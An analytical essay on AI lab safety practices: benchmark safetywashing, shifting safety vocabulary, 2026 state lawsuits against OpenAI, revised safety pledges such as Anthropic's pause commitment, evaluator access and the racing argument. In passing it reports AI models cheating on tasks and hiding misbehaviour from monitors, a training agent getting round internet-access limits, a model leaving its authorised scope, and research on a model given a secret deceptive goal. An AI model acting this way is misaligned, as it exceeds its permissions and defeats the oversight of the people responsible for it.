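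Ren and colleagues could not reliably predict from a benchmark's subject whether its scores would correlate with capability. In BBQ, a test of social bias, some questions can be answered from the text and others can't. Scores on the answerable questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, and scores on the unanswerable ones −37.3%. BBQ included the answerable questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

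The scoring formula can affect whether a calibration benchmark mostly tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

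### Properties that improve with capability

A property can improve with capability and still make people safer. If a larger model gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, patients benefit whether the improvement came from a safety team or from more computing power. A high correlation with capability therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is irrelevant to safety.

Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They advise safety researchers to leave problems that growth will solve and work on those that will persist or get worse. On this view, a lab is safetywashing if it takes credit for safety research it didn't do or implies that its models are becoming safer in every respect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 could be judged worse than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. A lab that published only its models' truthfulness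 scores would hide this difference.

The method also has limits. Safety scores might rise with capability partly because labs that can afford to train very capable models can also afford more safety training. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark with random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy scores on BBQ, a bias test, resembled scores on reasoning tests more than scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might pick John because of prejudice or poor reasoning, and the score can't distinguish the two. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy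 as their only bias result.

Models' scores on tests of refusal and over-refusal did not track their capability. But benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently, so a company could pick whichever test of "bias" gave its model the best result. Because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made.

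The choice of score matters even more for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The correct label is "unsafe" for 52.7% of the records. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that labeled every record "unsafe", with no ability to tell safe from unsafe, would identify all the unsafe records and be right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 score would be 0.69, higher than those of five of the 21 models tested in the paper.

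Wang and colleagues also show how small samples can mislead. Their results from seven models suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is still few enough that their smaller correlations could easily shift.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that safety training reduced agents' weaknesses more than greater capability alone would have. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes early evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. Labs can therefore make real progress on safety, but to judge that progress, outsiders need to see how a model compares with an equally capable one that lacks the new safety technique.

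### What safety means to engineers

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI labs of "safety revisionism". They argue that labs have taken their safety vocabulary from nuclear and defence engineering but dropped the requirements that gave it meaning.

Engineers in those fields judge a system for a particular use, against a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, helped found this approach. He recommended that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks people already accept. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether it was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI labs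 now both measure the risks and decide whether they are acceptable.

They illustrate the difference with safety integrity levels, which set how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. A level 1 system may fail between once in 10 times and once in 100. A system at level 4, the strictest, may fail at most once in 10,000 times. A filter that stopped 95% of attempts to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot would fail once in 20 times, which is only level 1. Even that rating overstates the filter's reliability, because people can keep trying to get past it, which isn't a problem for a safety valve. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

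Labs have also changed the meaning of a "safety case". In engineering, it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The acceptable level of risk has to be set first, because the argument is meant to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework used a safety case to help set that level. Other proposals contain a promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but don't specify how large a catastrophe this means or how unlikely it has to be.

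"Red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security, it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI labs use it to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model. An official who knows the older meanings might approve an AI system for military use, believing it had passed a much stricter examination.

The labs could fairly reply that a nuclear plant has one purpose, while people use a chatbot for millions of things that nobody can list in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that, in that case, nobody can certify the model as safe in general, because certification covers a particular use, as when aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. This argument is convincing for a system that picks military targets but harder to apply to a chatbot open to everyone. A lab could still set and publish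 a limit for a known hazard, such as how often its chatbot gives suicide instructions to teenagers.

Their evidence about the labs' vocabulary is stronger than their account of why it changed. They blame the change on talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks, but researchers who sincerely feared a new kind of accident might also have borrowed the closest familiar terms. The vocabulary could mislead an official in either case.

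### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints share long passages of text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds when the products were harmful. The states have not proved this in court.

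The states are relying on consumer protection laws. The wording varies, but many of these laws set a test similar to one that the Federal Trade Commission published in 1983. Under that test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The government usually doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive, though some states, including Arizona, require a wilful violation before a court can impose a fine.

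Courts also tend to excuse vague boasts. Suppose a company tells parents that its filter prevents teenagers from getting suicide instructions, but its own tests show that the filter fails in one in ten conversations. The claim could well mislead a reasonable parent, who might have forbidden the chatbot if he had known the failure rate. If the company had said only that it took safety seriously, a judge might decide that this was too vague for anyone to rely on. The states will therefore do best with specific statements that they can compare with OpenAI's records.

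The states' complaints describe a façade of safety that included OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit, a pledge of computing power for safety research, an app-store rating for ages 12 or 13 and up, and safeguards that users could easily get around. The states also say that whistleblowers' warnings should have alerted OpenAI to the dangers, and that it rushed from one model to the next without enough testing.

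The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide and violence. The complaints also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. TheWrap reported that the states want fines and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced testing and work on self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards.

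OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company added that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. It also said it would work with states on industry-wide rules.

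The average is a poor measure of use by the teenagers the states are most worried about. If 95 of 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other five used it for three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. Good safeguards today also would not make an earlier claim true.

OpenAI may have a better defence in the timing of the alleged incidents. According to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all of them may have happened before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. That could weaken the case for a court order more than the case for fines, because a court order is meant to stop continuing or future harm. The states replied that the new version might be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new version's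 protections did not work as intended.

Florida had been the first state to sue, on 1 June. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state asked a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and sought up to $10,000 for each violation. On 23 October, Texas followed the eight states with a suit that also named Altman. Oregon filed a $2 billion suit on 17 November that accused OpenAI of lying to parents (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*).

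California's suit, filed the day before Oregon's, mainly concerns the risk to the public from models that act outside their makers' control. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and alleged that the company had developed models that cheat on tasks and hide their misbehaviour from monitors. OpenAI answered that every major lab had identified the same problem, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the break-in.

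That reply is a better defense against the suggestion that OpenAI is unusually reckless than against the claim of deception, because a customer who has heard only that the product is safe may not know about a problem that every lab knows about. The published reports may be a stronger defense against the deception claim, at least for statements OpenAI made after the reports came out.

On 4 December, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) still described the eight states' claims as allegations, and no court had publicly ruled on them. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand OpenAI's internal test results and compare them, date by date, with what the company was telling parents.

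## Safety commitments compared with conduct

Critics often accuse AI labs of breaking safety promises, but labs abandon promises in different ways. A lab breaks a promise when the date or condition it named arrives and the lab does not do what it said it would. If it changes the terms before then, it has revised the promise. Some promises are too vague to break because nobody can say what would count as keeping them.

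A lab that promises to publish a safety report on the day it releases each new model breaks that promise if it releases a model without one. It revises the promise if it announces, a month before a release, that reports will now follow within 90 days. A lab that promises only to be open about safety could publish almost nothing and still claim to have kept its word.

Revising a safety commitment can do as much damage as breaking it. Employees may have joined the lab, and lawmakers may have chosen not to regulate it, because of the original terms. A promise to stop when the work becomes dangerous also gives little protection if the lab can rewrite it as the danger gets closer.

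### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do.

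Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported later that month that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. He cited about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked. They also told him that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%.

The two readings could require very different amounts of computing. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips for 100 units of work a year. It might owe the team 20 units every year, or 20 units in total over four years, which is five a year. A team that had received four units after ten months would have about a quarter of what it was due under the first reading, but would be roughly on schedule under the second.

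The pledge was therefore too vague for outsiders to prove that OpenAI had broken it, and the four years do not end until July 2027. Kahn's report is still good evidence that OpenAI did not treat the pledge as binding while the team existed. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power it has spent on this research each year.

In the same week as Leike's criticism, Kelsey Piper of Vox explained why former employees so rarely criticised OpenAI publicly. The company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the threat, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published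 company documents that contained the threat and carried his signature. OpenAI soon released most former employees from the agreements.

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements silenced the people who knew best whether it was keeping its commitments. The agreements did not themselves break a commitment, because OpenAI had never promised its staff the freedom to criticise it. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements and dropped them in July 2024. In its 2026 safety policy, Anthropic promises not to use such clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that a clause exists.

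### The clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other lab's.

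OpenAI revised the promise before it applied and without having used the exception. The requirement to announce any use of the exception is valuable because outsiders would know when OpenAI relied on it. The requirement to remain more protective than a rival is much weaker. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could fall to 70% and still meet it.

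OpenAI's best defence is that stricter rules at OpenAI may prevent little harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. Anthropic (2023) considered and rejected this argument when it wrote its first safety policy. It assessed a model's danger as if other companies' language models did not exist, because it feared that labs would otherwise use each other's carelessness to excuse their own.

### Late and missing safety reports

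In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group that included Google and xAI promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). It told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. On 16 April, it published a six-page card. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

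The White House promise had no deadline, so publishing the report three weeks after the release did not clearly break it. But Google's explanation was poor, because anyone could use the model for free within days of the release, and a safety report is most useful when people start using a product, whatever the company calls the release.

xAI missed a date it had set itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it planned to issue a revised version within three months. It took six. If a stated plan counts as a promise, xAI broke this one. In July it also released Grok 4 without a system card, which Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called "completely irresponsible". xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. Barak worked for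 a competitor, but his complaint was easy to verify, and until August nobody outside xAI could verify Hendrycks's answer.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic made the most demanding promise any frontier lab had made up to then. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the policy's safety procedures. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with tighter security and stricter controls on use at each higher level. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

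The procedure had to catch a model before it became dangerous. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective computing power, which accounts for better methods as well as more hardware, had grown fourfold. It aimed to have its tests give a warning at one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the tests would give a warning from 100. A model at 99 units would pass, but the next test, at 396, would give a warning before the model reached 600.

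Anthropic would then stop training unless it already had the next level's security measures in place. If closer study showed that the tests had been too sensitive, it could write better ones and resume training. Otherwise it would wait until the measures were ready. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to wait. It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

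In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, one early commenter thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause if its safety measures weren't yet good enough for more powerful models, despite what people inferred from its statements.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Previously, the exception had applied only when the other developer was a rogue state. Anthropic put the new version in a footnote.

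Anthropic introduced its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, before it was sure that its new model needed them. It kept its promise partly by narrowing the security standard days earlier, so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's parameters.

Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy now requires a delay only for a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, and only in certain competitive situations. The table shows what Anthropic would have to do in each situation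 if it lacked adequate safeguards.

| Anthropic's rivals | First version, 2023 | Version 2, 2024 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly behind | Pause | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| Close, and all have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| Close, and at least one has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, unless it uses the exception for rivals | No duty to delay |

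The last row describes a close race with a careless competitor, when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and the public might most want one. If even one such competitor exists, the duty in the row above no longer applies to Anthropic. Anthropic must still publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

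### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models had come close to some danger thresholds, but it could not tell from its tests whether they had crossed them. For example, the models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic also said that the American government had become more interested in competition than in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from intelligence agencies.

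Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped developing AI and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had understood the original pledge to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it could not control. Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf called the revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some now thought lab promises worthless. Nathan Calvin of Encode later listed the change among Anthropic's failings. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

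GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first disliked Anthropic's revision of its safety policy but came to accept most of it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They argued that under the old policy, Anthropic could either pause and fall behind, or use the policy's exception and be tempted to play down the added risk. They preferred that Anthropic admit it would not pause and explain why. They also pointed out that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was firmer than it was, and they worried that other labs would use the revision as an excuse.

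Williams and Freund's argument gives too little weight to embarrassment. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception while building something dangerous, and explain itself to the press, its staff and probably Congress. Wanting to avoid that gave it a reason to get the safeguards ready. Publishing a Risk Report that admits to a high risk will attract less attention, as Williams and Freund concede.

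As far as the public record shows, Anthropic never continued past a point where it had promised to pause, and it revised the promise before it applied. It also followed its own procedure for amendments. But it made the change because it expected that keeping the promise would require a large sacrifice, and such a promise is meant to hold in that situation. Critics can therefore reasonably discount its other conditional promises. Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by July 2026.

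### Scoring the companies

Single cases can mislead, since critics naturally pick the worst ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against eight commitments, which most of the companies had made in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws, and gave a point only if they found evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

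OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies scored worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where 11 of the 16 received no points. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.

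A company may have scored low only because it didn't publish what it had done. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models, but not to publish proof that they kept their other promises, and a full account of their security would help thieves. High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models of that kind and got most of those points automatically. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research in the year it dissolved its superalignment team, though it didn't get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams. The White House had worded many of the promises so loosely that Wang and colleagues gave points for any reasonable step, even if the company also did things that worked against the promise.

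The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of experts used public documents and information from the companies to assess nine of them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the six areas assessed as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported scores of 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 (C) for OpenAI and 2.01 (C) for Google DeepMind. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

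The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute added that the same four companies had once banned military uses of their models but had gradually come to seek defence work. The institute organised the pause letter and is not a neutral judge, but it still ranked first the lab whose revision had most angered safety advocates.

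The index ranked Anthropic first and the White House study ranked OpenAI first, partly because they measured different things. The study looked for evidence that companies had kept a fixed list of promises from 2023, while the index grades whether a company's whole approach is good enough. A company could keep every promise on a modest list and still get a poor grade from the institute.

### What public documents leave out

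Neither comparison can show how a lab divides its computing power, whether managers overrule its safety staff, or what it found in tests it did not publish. A lab's own reports help only if outsiders can check the reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

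Anthropic gave METR an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the published report had no specific redactions for METR to assess but relied heavily on evidence that was not public, including internal tests and monitoring. Someone with only the published report could not have repeated METR's check. Anthropic's policy did not yet require this review, so the company deserves some credit for inviting METR, which then disagreed with it.

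### Promises that cost the labs something

Labs have also made commercial sacrifices. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release one generally until June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. He also cited Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. These were mostly choices rather than promises, but they count against the view that Anthropic will never put safety before revenue.

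The training pauses of 2026 are better evidence because both leading labs interrupted their main work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended some of its latest models' reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

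OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

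These pauses fit OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as at release for a model at the "Critical" level, such as GPT-6 Astra. But the labs stopped only after their agents had attacked real organisations, whereas Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop before a model became dangerous.

The summer's pauses also weaken Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 a little. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after its largest training run resumed, so a lab can evidently pause for weeks and remain at the frontier. Anthropic could fairly answer that its old promise might have required a pause lasting years, especially if it had to wait for security that RAND considered impossible.

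### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors. The six are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

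These terms are better than those Anthropic apparently wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Other evaluators still have much less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

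Anthropic said an evaluator needs expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison favors Anthropic, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or decide which records the regulator may read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks get whole teams with decades of practice.

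In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR later investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. But it warned that the public version omitted some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

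The missing material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which readers would need to judge how long it could last. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings meant that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which makes a model "highly capable" under version 3.0. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. If it agreed with Cotra, it would have to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on the model, but it would have to pause only if it also had a clear lead or all its close rivals had strong safeguards.

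## Warning of catastrophe while racing to build

A simpler charge against AI labs is that people who believe their technology may kill everyone should not be building it. The charge rests on three premises: a lab's leaders think advanced AI has a serious chance of causing human extinction, nobody should expose other people to such a danger without their agreement, and training increasingly capable models exposes them to it. If all three are true, the lab should stop, even if it has kept every safety promise.

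Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how this criticism differs from an accusation of broken promises. When Wired asked him whether the company was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet". Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter post hostile to Coxon, treats that answer as a sign that he had nothing to reveal. But he was objecting to the race itself, which a company can join without breaking its promises.

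The charge of inconsistency applies only to people who believe in the danger. Executives who dismiss the risk of extinction may be wrong, but they aren't contradicting themselves by building AI. The charge therefore applies most strongly to Anthropic, whose leaders have been unusually outspoken about the risks. A lab could avoid it by saying less about them, but that would leave everyone else worse informed.

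### "If not us, someone worse"

Anthropic has had an answer since its early years. It runs as follows.

1. Other companies will build advanced AI whether or not a careful one does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely.
3. A careful developer should therefore join the race and stay near the front.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the ability to experiment on frontier models. Results from a weak model might not hold for a strong one, so researchers need strong models to experiment on. His colleague Evan Hubinger was then planning to build a version of Claude with a secret goal, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether ordinary training would remove the deception.

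Kaplan's argument is a better case for access to frontier models than for building them. The METR employees now working inside Anthropic, for example, study its models without training any of their own. But a careful lab might also lower the risk by setting an example, or by building the most powerful systems first and handling them better than others would. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Coxon, Anthropic's staff relied on this last idea because they thought no rival would act as responsibly.

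Rivals can use the same argument. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Each lab is then one of the competitors that other labs cite, and the claim that others will build AI anyway is true partly because so many people believe it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought that George's integrity mattered as well as the outcome, and anyone who agrees may reject Anthropic's defence even if its presence lowers the risk. George also has a better excuse than Anthropic, because somebody was going to take his job anyway, whereas Anthropic's founders added a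 new competitor to the race.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| What the careful lab does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 12% |
| Joins, without speeding up the race | 10% |
| Joins, and speeds up the race | 13% |

The lab's caution lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. If its arrival also makes everyone hurry, and that raises the risk by three points, the world would have been safer without the lab. The three-step argument omits this effect, so its conclusion depends on an unstated premise that joining does not speed up the race by much.

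A lab that is unsure whether joining will speed up the race can still calculate its expected risk. If it puts the probability at *p*, its expected risk from joining is (10 + 3*p*)%. This equals 12% when *p* is two-thirds, so the lab should join only if it thinks the probability is lower than that.

The 12% figure also depends on the first step, that others will build the technology anyway. If nobody else would, the risk from staying out might be close to zero, and by building it the careful lab would create the danger it hoped to reduce.

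Even the best row in the table is alarming. A 10% risk of catastrophe is better than 12%, but no regulator would license an aeroplane with either risk. The argument can justify a lab's decision to join the race rather than stay out, given what its competitors are doing, but it doesn't follow that the public should accept the result or that a government able to restrain all the labs should leave them alone.

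### Has Anthropic sped up the race?

The evidence of Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI development is indirect, because no one can know what would have happened since 2021 without the company. In July 2023, Vox reported that Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion and OpenAI more than $11 billion. ChatGPT had already started the AI boom. Anthropic's effect was probably small at that point, because its competitors had more money and better-known products.

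That is much harder to argue in late 2026. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed reasons to doubt that Anthropic was still the company it claimed to be. According to Mowshowitz, they included deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip design team, and huge spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Amodei called these ordinary, but ordinary competition speeds up a race. Calvin also cited a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which means that a company that believes it has to speed up whenever a rival does.

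The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* claims that Anthropic's focus on coding has advanced recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company. The claim is hard to check because the labs don't publish comparable figures on how much of their research AI does. METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before supports the claim that research is accelerating, but not the comparison with Anthropic's rivals.

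There is also evidence that having a careful lab helps. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic adopted its own in 2023, and lawmakers later borrowed from those frameworks. Anthropic also kept Mythos from general release for months. However, competitors can just as easily copy a lab that weakens its commitments, as Anthropic did when it revised its policy in February.

The defence may therefore have been right in 2021 but wrong by 2026. A small newcomer barely speeds up a race, whereas a leader sets the pace that others try to match. But leaving now would differ from never having joined, since much of Anthropic's staff, money and business might go to its rivals.

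### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, after about three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that staff at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that staff at Anthropic had grasped them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

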